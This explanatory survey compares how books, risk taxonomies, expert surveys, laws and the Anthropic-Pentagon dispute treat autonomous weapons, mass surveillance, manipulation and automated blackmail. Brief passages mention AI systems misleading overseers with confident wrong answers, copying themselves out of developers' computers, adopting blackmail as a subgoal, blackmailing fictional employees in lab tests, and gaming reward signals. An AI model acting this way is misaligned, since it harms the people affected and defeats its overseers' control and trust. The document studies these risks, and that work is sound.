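# Autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, manipulation and automated blackmail as dangers of AI

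## Where the list comes from and the terms it needs

Autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, manipulation and automated blackmail are four dangers that writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often name together. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Mass surveillance means watching a whole population, not just named suspects. It becomes automated surveillance when machines collect, link and interpret the data with few or no human watchers. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, usually without the person noticing. Blackmail is extortion (getting money or compliance by threats) in which the threat is to reveal something damaging. It counts as automated blackmail when software finds the damaging material, makes the threat or negotiates with the victim.

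People killed, spied on, deceived and blackmailed one another long before computers. Writers on AI worry that machines could take over the labour this requires, such as informing for a secret police or reading letters for a blackmailer. That would make the harm scalable, meaning it could grow by adding machines without adding people in proportion.

### Russell's chapter

Stuart Russell (2019) covers all four dangers in about ten pages of *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote a leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Most of the book is about a different problem, how people can keep control of machines that become more capable than they are. Chapter 4, "Misuses of AI", comes before most of that argument and deals mainly with harm that people do with AI on purpose.

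The chapter opens on page 103 with surveillance, under the heading "The automated Stasi". Russell uses the Stasi, the East German secret police, to show how much surveillance work machines could take over. On page 104 he turns to what the watchers could do with their knowledge: "the next step is to modify your behavior". The first method he describes, which he calls rather crude, is "automated, personalized blackmail". A system that listens, reads or watches detects a person doing something they should not, then writes to them to extract money, or obedience if the aim is political control or espionage. On page 105 Russell adds that such software already existed and names a bot from 2016.

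The subtler method, on pages 105 and 106, changes what people see instead of threatening them. It includes messages tailored to one reader's habits, fabricated video and audio, and large numbers of false accounts. Page 106 also describes a more direct method, in which a government that can observe everyone's behaviour rewards and punishes them for it. On pages 107 to 110, Russell argues for a "right to mental security", meaning a right to live in a largely true information environment, and discusses remedies such as fact-checking. He reaches lethal autonomous weapons only on pages 110 to 113, where his main objection is that they are scalable. The rest of the chapter is largely about machines taking people's jobs, which is an odd fit for the title "Misuses".

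Surveillance therefore links three of the threats, since it supplies the blackmailer with guilty secrets and the manipulator with a record of habits. Weapons are less closely connected to the other three. Russell remarks on page 111 that a weapon could pick out individuals by face recognition, as a surveillance camera could, and on page 113 that the mere threat of such attacks would serve as a tool of terror and oppression. Otherwise weapons have their own heading and argument.

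Russell (2022) gave a different version of the list in *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, in a sentence about AI "in its present state". He named cybercrime, surveillance, disinformation and political manipulation as misuses, and listed lethal autonomous weapons separately, alongside inequality, bias and the loss of human roles in the economy and in social life. He did not mention blackmail by name, though cybercrime would cover much of it. Disinformation was mainly a new label, since the book had already treated fabricated video and false accounts as ways of steering people. Russell left these matters to the other essays in the volume and wrote about the consequences of building AI that can learn any task. Since the list varies even within one author's work, it is a working selection and not a fixed scheme.

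### Degrees of autonomy

"Autonomous" is the word most likely to mislead, because in ordinary speech it suggests a will of one's own. Russell quotes a German government statement that treated the ability to learn and develop self-awareness as indispensable to an autonomous weapon (p. 110). He compares this to saying that a missile must travel faster than light to count as a missile. His own standard for autonomy is that of a chess program, which needs neither consciousness nor a purpose of its own (pp. 110–111). A person gives the program the mission of winning, and it works out where to move its pieces and which enemy pieces to take.

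Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and divide it into six levels, from none to full. For the four threats, three coarser degrees are enough:

- A system can execute a command. Someone tells it to compare a face with a list, and it does that and nothing more.
- A system can choose how to reach a goal that a person has set, as the chess program does.
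- A system can choose intermediate goals as well, over many steps. Suppose someone asks it to organise a conference. It works out that it needs a venue, that the venue needs a budget and that the budget needs a word with the finance office, and it sends the email.

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as organising a conference, using tools like email or code.

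This ladder combines how closely a person supervises the system with how complicated a goal the system can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use separate scales for these, and on their scale of goal complexity the ability to break a goal into subgoals appears only at the middle level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise treats autonomy as a design choice that need not follow from capability. In its example, an agent receives the same request each time, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, while its developer gives the user a larger or smaller part in the work. An agent that plans very well might therefore wait for approval before every action, while a weapon that can hardly plan might kill without anyone's approval.

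Autonomous weapons also differ from target-recommendation systems in whether a person must approve the attack. A target-recommendation system proposes whom or what to attack and leaves the decision to a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not discuss weapons here, but they make the same distinction in medicine, between software that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to review and software that administers the treatment through a connected device. Both kinds of software could perform the same analysis.

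Mass surveillance needs the least autonomy of the four. Software that matches faces or flags keywords applies the same instruction to every image or phone call, and it can monitor a whole country this way without choosing anything. Combining a person's purchases, movements and messages into a profile takes more capable software, but it doesn't require more autonomy.

An autonomous weapon, like the chess program, needs the ability to choose how to pursue a goal that someone else sets. A commander sets the area and the criterion for targets, and the weapon finds and attacks whatever meets the criterion. Manipulation through a social-media feed needs the same ability, because the operator sets a goal such as more clicks and the software picks the items. But a propagandist who wants a thousand false comments needs only a program that follows instructions.

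Automated blackmail can involve anything from a simple tool to an agent. A criminal can have software write a threatening letter on command. The system that Russell describes must notice a misdeed, start a correspondence and press for as much as it can get. Carrying out these steps in order brings it close to being an agent. An agent might also adopt blackmail as an intermediate goal while pursuing something harmless that its user asked for.

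None of the four threats requires full autonomy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define as performing all tasks without oversight or control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, cites a 2025 work by Jovanović and Campbell for the statement that no such agent is yet in operation. Even lower levels of autonomy involve a trade, because, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, a system gains autonomy only as people direct and check it less often. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) puts it more bluntly, stating that the more autonomous a system is, the more control people give up. Needing fewer hours of supervision also makes a harm scalable.

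### Misuse, accident, misalignment and structural pressure

How much a system does by itself is a separate question from why it causes harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) says that people had come to usually sort the dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, as when a criminal fakes a voice or a photograph to trick someone into handing over a password. In an accident, the system behaves in a way that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

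Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the division into misuse and accidents missed a good deal, and added structural risk, or structural pressure. This is when a technology changes the situation in which people act and so leads to harm, even though nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. Their example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways ran on such tightly interlocking schedules that governments had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and this helped to bring on a war that few of them wanted. They acknowledge that historians still argue about this, but the example illustrates the test for structural pressure, which is whether the danger would have gone away if one person had behaved differently. It often would have in cases of misuse and accidents, but mostly would not under structural pressure, because the next person in that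 position would face the same incentives.

The categories can overlap in a single event. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. On this account, the crash was both an accident and a result of structural pressure. Russell mentions the same crash on page 57 of his book, but quotes only the company's explanation, that it wanted to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

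Misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. Under the older division it would be a kind of accident. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) separates it from mistakes, in which the system does not know that harm will follow. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper's example is a system that gives its overseers confident answers that it knows are wrong but that are good enough to survive scrutiny.

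That definition depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues say they use very broadly, to include even a learned, "instinctive" bias. They separate misalignment from mistakes because the two need different defences. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can prevent most mistakes, but for misalignment they want the kind of defences a company uses against an employee it cannot trust.

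They also warn that their areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. Researchers disagree about the terms too. In the comments on a forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one person places negligence somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the first-named author of the DeepMind paper, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing.

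Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's wishes. This covers a hacker with a chatbot, but it excludes an arms manufacturer that wants its weapon to kill and a company that builds a monitoring system for a secret police. To cover all four threats, misuse has to mean harm that a person intends and brings about with an AI system, whatever the developer intended. Russell's chapter title only makes sense with this wider meaning.

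Even the wider meaning leaves out structural pressure, which can push people to build weapons they would rather not build. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought his country would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Zwetsloot and Dafoe also count the erosion of privacy among the harms that AI could cause without anyone obviously misusing it, because data become easier to collect, pass on and sell.

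A remedy for one source of harm does not always help with another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think approaches without this side effect are possible in principle. Their argument concerns future, generally intelligent systems, but the same problem arises on a smaller scale, since an assistant that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a blackmailer.

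### Reinforcement learning and the reward signal

Reinforcement learning trains software through the consequences of its actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote the definition by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote a well-known textbook on the method: learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The reward signal is a number that the system receives after it acts. In training, the system observes its situation, acts, receives the number, and revises its estimate of how good that action is in that situation. It repeats these steps, often millions of times. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the system might meet.

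Russell's example, on pages 55 and 56, is DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play forty-nine Atari video games. Its only input was the pixels on the screen, and its reward was the game score. Nobody gave it any concept of objects, motion or shooting, yet it eventually outplayed a professional human player in most of the games.

Usually the system does not go for the largest immediate reward. It learns to maximise a discounted sum,

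r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …,

averaged over whatever chance may bring. Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take γ = 0.9 and a game with two possible moves. The first wins 1 point at once and nothing afterwards, so it is worth 1. The second wins nothing until the fourth reward, which is 5 points, so it is worth 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.6. The system will learn to make the second move and give up the quick point. When the "situation" includes a person's opinions or habits, the same arithmetic can favour changing the person now for the sake of rewards later.

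A lot of AI uses supervised learning instead, in which software studies examples that people have already labelled. This is enough to teach it to recognise a face, a spoken word or a tank, and surveillance and weapons rely heavily on this kind of recognition. Reinforcement learning matters more where software acts on people and they respond quickly in ways a computer can count, such as clicks, replies and payments. On page 105, Russell calls money "the perfect reward signal" for a blackmail system.

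The method's weakness is that the number measures only what somebody chose to count. Russell describes (pages 56 and 57) a simulation that was meant to evolve fast-moving creatures but produced enormously tall ones, which moved fast by falling over. That was simulated evolution, not reinforcement learning, but a reward signal can go wrong in the same way. The result is a simple case of misalignment, in which the system does what raises the number instead of what its designer meant.

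Russell writes on page 106 that a government that rewards and punishes citizens according to their measured behaviour treats them "as reinforcement learning algorithms". He expects the same failure there, because citizens would try to raise their official scores, much as universities have learned to do with their rankings.

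## How catalogues of AI risk sort the four threats

Catalogues of AI risk often include all four threats but seldom group them together. Each catalogue sorts threats by a rule, such as what is attacked, who does the harm or why, and that rule determines which ones share a category. Surveys, company policies and laws then borrow these categories, so a survey that asks about "weapons and cyberattacks" gets one figure for both.

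### Sorting by target, by cause and by power

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) sort deliberate harms into attacks on digital security (computer systems), physical security (people and things) and political security (public life). They put autonomous weapons under physical security. They group surveillance and manipulation under political security because they expect software to work out people's moods and beliefs from data about them, which helps propagandists choose what to tell them.

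Blackmail has no heading in this scheme and is hard to place, since a blackmailer doesn't damage a computer, a body or, usually, a government. The closest examples come under digital security. One is software that picks victims by estimating their wealth and willingness to pay. Another is software that talks with victims of ransomware, a program that locks someone's files until they pay. Ransomware is extortion, and it becomes blackmail only if the criminals also threaten to publish what they have taken.

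*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) instead sorts risks by their source, under four headings: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks (accidents and carelessness inside the bodies that build AI) and rogue AIs that people can no longer control. Manipulation comes under malicious use, and so does surveillance, as one of the ways a small group could seize and keep power. Autonomous weapons are also meant to do harm, but they come under the AI race because the pressure to build them comes from each army's fear of falling behind the others. Blackmail again has no heading. The paper recommends restricting access to dangerous systems and making developers legally liable to counter malicious use, and international coordination to counter a race.

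A third rule sorts the threats by who would hold the technology. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI "in the hands of a few powerful actors" could make possible automated warfare, mass manipulation fitted to each person, and pervasive surveillance. That sentence covers three of the four threats, all of which a government or a very large company would be best placed to carry out. The sentence before it mentions large-scale crime alongside terrorism. Blackmail would presumably belong there, though the paper does not name it. Russell is one of the paper's 25 authors, and this version of the list omits blackmail, as his 2022 essay does.

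The same paper returns to weapons and manipulation as things an AI system might do on its own. A misaligned system could win people's trust and influence important decision-makers, and in an open conflict it could deploy weapons. Bengio and colleagues want outside auditors to check for the relevant abilities before release, including large-scale persuasion and the development of autonomous weapons. A rule based on who holds the technology does not work for these cases, because the danger is that no one controls it.

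Russell and Andrew Critch also sort AI risks by accountability. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, describes their scheme as a decision tree whose categories include side effects that someone willingly accepted and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon by criminals or by states, so the same blackmail software would fall into different classes depending on whether a gang or a secret service ran it. Arda's own taxonomy covers only political risks. It sorts twelve of them into four groups, including geopolitical pressures, malicious usage, and violations of privacy and trust, and he acknowledges that they overlap.

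Arda's survey of earlier work also shows how much a catalogue depends on its purpose. Google DeepMind researchers, writing in 2023 about systems that generate text and images, put fraud and weapons under one heading because AI makes both cheaper for people who want to do harm. Specialists in military AI have little need to cover mass surveillance, manipulation or blackmail. A 2018 scheme from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the US government, divides the dangers of military AI into ethical, operational and strategic risks, and lists privacy among the ethical ones. A later scheme from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research sorts the risks to global security into miscalculation, escalation and the spread of the technology.

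The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that Yoshua Bengio chairs on behalf of some thirty governments, covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Its chapters on malicious use deal with criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The chapter on criminal activity mentions blackmail alongside scams, fraud and sexual images made without consent. Neither autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance has a chapter, probably in large part because of the report's limited scope. A weapon that homes in on a radar signal, or a camera network that matches faces, can run on software built for that one job. The lack of chapters on these two threats is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous they are.

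### The three boxes of the MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest attempt to bring such lists together is a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the literature systematically, asked experts what they had missed, and collected 74 documents that classify AI risks, from which they took 1,725 entries. They complain that writers use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data, or that citizens are free from government surveillance.

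Slattery and colleagues sort the entries in two ways. Their Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. Their Domain Taxonomy sorts by the kind of harm, in seven domains with 24 subdomains. One domain, "malicious actors and misuse", has three subdomains, and all four threats appear in them:

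- Subdomain 4.1 covers disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. The examples are large disinformation campaigns, malicious surveillance, and automated censorship and propaganda, where the aim is to manipulate politics, opinion or behaviour.
- Subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. It includes malicious software, lethal autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
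- Subdomain 4.3 covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, meaning uses of AI to gain a personal advantage over someone. Blackmail is one example, and so are cheating, plagiarism, impersonation and the creation of humiliating or sexual images.

Names are more reliable than numbers for looking these up, because the numbers have changed. On the project's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists fraud and scams as 4.2.

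The Causal Taxonomy does little to separate the four threats. It classifies a state that spies on its citizens, an army that sends out an autonomous weapon, a propagandist and a blackmailer the same way, as humans who cause harm intentionally after deployment. It does separate blackmail by a human from blackmail by an AI agent pursuing some goal, where the cause is the AI system. The harm still counts as intentional, since Slattery and colleagues use the word for any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The Domain Taxonomy would place this second case under subdomain 7.1, on AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones, rather than under misuse. The definition of that subdomain mentions manipulation and deception but not blackmail.

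Putting different threats in one category matters more when someone wants to judge how serious they are or decide what to do about them than it does in a database, where a reader can look at the individual entries. Subdomain 4.2, which covers both cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, is the clearest case. A criminal with a laptop can use AI to write malicious software, and the victims mostly lose money or data. Armed forces are the main users of autonomous weapons, which they buy openly and intend to kill. Software companies can patch the flaw that an attacker exploited, but an autonomous weapon that works as its owner wishes has no flaw to patch, so governments would have to agree to limit it.

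Subdomain 4.3 has a similar problem. A victim of fraud believes something false, so teaching people to recognise a cloned voice or a fake invoice helps. But a victim of blackmail may understand the situation perfectly, and knowing how to spot fakes doesn't help if the compromising photograph is genuine.

Subdomain 4.1 covers only "malicious" surveillance that aims to manipulate. Suppose a government tracks every citizen's movements to catch tax evaders and sincerely believes this is good policy. This is mass surveillance by any ordinary standard, but it fits the definition badly. It might fit better under 2.1, which covers obtaining or inferring private information without consent, or under 6.1, which covers concentrated power.

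Manipulation is the most scattered of the four. Political manipulation goes into 4.1 and manipulation for private gain into 4.3. Personalised falsehoods that leave people in separate "filter bubbles" go into 3.2, and the exploitation of a user's trust in a chatbot goes into 5.1. The ability of an AI system to persuade and manipulate is in 7.2, "dangerous capabilities", together with the ability to develop weapons. Each placement is reasonable, but finding out how seriously a group of experts took manipulation would require adding up parts of five categories, and no one has measured those parts separately.

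### What 272 experts rated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on all 24 of the repository's subdomains. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. It ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

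For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the years 2025 to 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which companies and governments take no further measures against AI risk, and once on the assumption that they take practical and affordable measures. Each level has a description for ten areas of harm. For physical harm, for instance, "substantial" means between 1 and 99 casualties, "severe" means up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" means more than a million. Harm that kills no one can also count as catastrophic, including financial losses above $100 billion, a total surveillance state, a global loss of privacy, or authoritarian rule that has become impossible to remove.

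Under business as usual, the panel's mean estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from cyberattacks and weapons was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). Only "dangerous capabilities" scored higher, at 21.5%. The interval reflects how far the panel's average might shift with a different draw of experts, and the true risk may lie outside it. With practical measures in place, the figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%.

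Saeri and colleagues also let every expert choose up to three risks that worried them most, regardless of their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%).

The other two misuse categories, 4.1 and 4.3, scored lower on severity. Neither was among the five most severe risks, which had mean scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. With practical measures, 4.1 and 4.3 each had a probability of catastrophe between 5% and 10%. That is high for a five-year period, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%, including the category that covers plagiarism. Fraud and scams was also not among the five risks that experts most often named as a top concern. The fifth of these was named by 21.6% of the experts.

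No figure in the study is about autonomous weapons alone, so the experts' 21.0% can't be read as an estimate for them, or even as an upper limit. Saeri and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that the category runs from national programmes for autonomous weapons to lone individuals misusing ready-made AI tools. They kept the categories broad because finer ones would have made an already long survey unmanageable.

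The experts' written comments suggest that many of them had cyberattacks in mind. Saeri and colleagues print five excerpts for this category, chosen partly because they reflect patterns in the wider set of comments. Four are about cyberattacks. The fifth is about who should be responsible and mentions robotics and biological tools only in passing. None discusses a weapon that picks its own targets. Five excerpts are a small sample, and an editor might have chosen others, but they do not support reading the 21.0% as mainly a judgement about autonomous weapons.

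The financial threshold for catastrophe may also have raised the figure. One expert takes the threshold to be $20 billion a year, or $100 billion spread over five years, and writes that cyberattacks already cost more than that. Another makes the same argument about financial scams. The threshold was $10 billion in the pilot, and Saeri and colleagues raised it because some risks already did more damage than that every year. An expert who reasons this way can give a high probability of catastrophe without having any deaths in mind, while another who gives the same number may be thinking of a war, and the average combines both answers.

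The categories also overlap. The same comment, about criminals who build AI into hacking tools and sell the result as a service, appears under AI security, under cyberattacks and weapons, and under fraud. One expert raises government surveillance under the concentration of power, imagining the three largest AI companies selling their data to the state. Another mentions decisions in the "killchain" (the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it) under unfair discrimination, because a biased system might choose its targets by ethnic group. Saeri and colleagues describe the taxonomy in one place as designed to have no overlaps, but acknowledge in another that two of its categories overlap in practice.

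The experts saw the full names and definitions, so they rated surveillance as part of 4.1 and blackmail as part of 4.3, with no separate score for either. The published charts obscure this by shortening 4.1 to "disinformation & influence" and 4.3 to "fraud & scams", so a reader could conclude that nobody had asked about surveillance or blackmail. None of the five excerpts for 4.3 mentions blackmail either.

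Categories that combine different threats also make it harder to assign responsibility. The experts assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. This makes sense for fraud, which governments have good reason to reduce, but governments are often the customers for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The commenter on cyberattacks and weapons puts the main responsibility on whoever deploys the system, because they run the networks and respond to incidents. That reasoning suits a company that has been hacked, but the deployer of an autonomous weapon is an army that intends the attack.

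Saeri and colleagues' estimates also call for caution because they surveyed specialists in AI risk, who are not trained forecasters and may worry more than their peers, especially as some nominated themselves. Each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, with 84 claiming expertise in cyberattacks and weapons, 96 in disinformation and surveillance, and 93 in fraud. About 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the comparison is loose because one of them required about 800 million deaths, against one million in this study. The study is good evidence that these specialists regard misuse of AI as a serious near-term danger, but it gives little basis for ranking the four threats.

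### Ranking crimes

*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) lists blackmail separately from fraud, and drones separately from hacking. The team, at University College London, collected examples of possible crimes from research, news and fiction. At a two-day workshop, people from universities, the police, defence, government and private companies then rated each crime by how much it would harm its victims, how much a criminal would gain, how easy it would be to carry out and how hard it would be to stop.

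Large-scale blackmail was in the highest of three groups, along with tailored phishing (deceptive messages written for one recipient), fake audio and video of real people, and fake news. The middle group included the misuse of military robots and autonomous attack drones. This is nearly the reverse of the Delphi result, where the category containing blackmail scored well below the one containing weapons.

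Much of the difference comes from the criteria. The workshop considered profit and ease in its rating, and blackmail does well on both because it is scalable and many victims will pay quietly. Crashing a drone into a crowd does terrible harm but earns nothing. The Delphi panel considered only harm, on a scale whose top level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, and few people would expect blackmail to reach that level.

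The workshop also asked only about crime. An army that uses autonomous weapons within the law of war commits no crime, and neither does a state whose laws permit it to watch everyone. The ranking includes military robots because criminals might get hold of them, and its closest item to mass surveillance is AI-assisted stalking, which is in the lowest group. The ranks come from a single workshop, held before systems like ChatGPT could write a convincing letter on request. They are useful mainly for showing that blackmail looks small or large depending on whether one asks about the worst case or the likely one.

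### Lists written as prohibitions

Some lists set out what nobody should be allowed to do. Because a prohibition has to define exactly what it forbids, these lists tend to be narrower than catalogues of risk, and their exceptions matter as much as their headings.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) is the main example in law. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is likely to. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty to the same effect. A campaign to sway voters would not easily meet the test of significant harm. The Act mostly deals with AI for influencing elections by classing it as high-risk, which imposes duties without banning it.

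The Article prohibits several surveillance practices. It bans building face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Public and private bodies may not score people on their social behaviour if this leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or occurs in an unrelated context, a rule that would cover some forms of the scheme Russell describes on page 106. The police may not use live face recognition in public places, except to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. This last ban does not cover later searches of recorded footage, which are subject to other rules.

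Autonomous weapons are missing from the prohibited practices in Article 5 of the EU AI Act because Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act. Arda counts the military exclusion among the gaps that leave room for later action. The Article 2 exclusion can also cover mass surveillance, since a security service can claim a national security purpose for watching the public. Article 5 doesn't mention blackmail either, but that gap is harmless because ordinary criminal law already forbids blackmail, whatever tools the blackmailer uses.

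The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. The call has no fixed list, but its organisers offer examples of possible limits, including lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance with social scoring, and AI that passes itself off as human. The last would ban one means of manipulation. Blackmail is again not among the examples. The organisers are looking for things that states have yet to forbid, not for everything that is dangerous.

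Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discusses these dangers at greater length in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He classes fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and AI strategic advisers together as tools that a government or another group could use to seize power and keep it. Bengio and colleagues follow a similar rule. He discusses blackmail separately, in the part on AI systems that escape control, where he mentions laboratory tests in which Anthropic's own model blackmailed fictional employees. He thinks democracies should simply refuse to carry out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He finds autonomous weapons a harder case because a democracy might need them to defend itself, and he asks for great caution and safeguards against abuse.

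Within weeks, two of these items were at the centre of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the department, which in February 2026 insisted on terms permitting any lawful use. Anthropic would not agree without exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei explained the exceptions in a public statement on 26 February. The department said it did not want to do either, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the military carried out.

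On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures. A second designation rested on a different statute, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it while considering the case.

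Both exceptions were narrow. "Domestic" still allowed Claude to be used for foreign intelligence, and "fully" still allowed partially autonomous weapons, which Amodei called vital in his statement. He objected to mass domestic surveillance in principle, and pointed out that the law had not caught up, since the government could buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A term allowing any lawful use would therefore have permitted a good deal of surveillance. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current AI was not reliable enough. This is weaker than Russell's objection that such weapons are scalable, because better AI would reduce the reliability problem but make scalability more worrying. In his own essay, Amodei comes closer to Russell's view, fearing that a very small number of people could command an entire army of drones.

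The table shows where each list puts the four threats. "No heading" means a threat has no category or item of its own, though the text may mention it.

| Catalogue or list | Sorting rule | Autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance | Manipulation | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Kind of security damaged | Physical security | Political security | Political security | No heading; related extortion under digital security |
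| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Source of the danger | AI race | Malicious use | Malicious use | No heading |
| Bengio and colleagues | Who holds the technology | Powerful actors | Powerful actors | Powerful actors | No heading; would fall under crime |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Risks of general-purpose AI | No heading | No heading | Malicious use | Malicious use, under criminal activity |
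| Slattery and colleagues | Kind of harm | 4.2, with cyberattacks | 4.1, with disinformation | Mainly 4.1 and 4.3 | 4.3, with fraud |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Threat from crime | Middle group, in criminal hands | No heading; stalking in lowest group | Fake news in highest group | Highest group |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Banned practices | Outside the Act if exclusively military | Some practices banned | Banned if significant harm is likely | No heading |
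| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Proposed international limits | Example of a limit | Example of a limit | AI posing as human | No heading |
| Amodei's essay | How AI could go wrong | Seizing power | Seizing power | Seizing power | Loss of control |
| Anthropic's contract exceptions | Uses refused to the US military | Refused if fully autonomous | Refused if domestic | No heading | No heading |

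## Weapons that select and attack targets themselves

Armies and diplomats need a more exact definition of "autonomous weapons" than a list of AI dangers requires, because the definition determines which weapons a treaty would forbid or an officer must get permission to build.

### Three definitions and four weapons

Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (p. 110) that the United Nations defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that "locate, select, and eliminate human targets without human intervention". He gives no reference for the wording, and the states discussing the subject at the UN had not agreed on a definition when he wrote. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, adopted its current position in 2021. It describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The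 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

"Select" is the only verb in all three definitions. "Locate" suggests that the weapon searches for its targets, which the other two do not require. "Eliminate" means to kill or destroy, while "apply force" also covers wounding and disabling. "Engage" is a military term for attacking, whether or not the attack succeeds.

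The word "human" before "targets" makes a larger difference. Taken literally, the wording Russell quotes excludes a weapon that hunts only tanks or radar stations, while the other two definitions include it. Like the ICRC and Pentagon definitions, the provisional *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS), the body of national delegates that works on these weapons, is not limited to human targets. It describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target".

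The definitions also differ in how they describe the absence of a person. "Without human intervention" can't be literally true, since somebody always builds the weapon and sends it out. The words "once activated" and "further" in the directive account for this. The directive also counts a weapon as autonomous if an operator is watching and could override it, as long as it can attack without the operator's input. The ICRC explains its own phrase to mean that, after a person activates the weapon, it triggers a strike when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description such as a shape or a radio signal. The user therefore doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

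Applied to real weapons, the three wordings give different answers:

| Weapon | Wording quoted by Russell | ICRC | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Doubtful, since it does not look for anyone | Yes, a rudimentary one | Outside the directive, which exempts mines |
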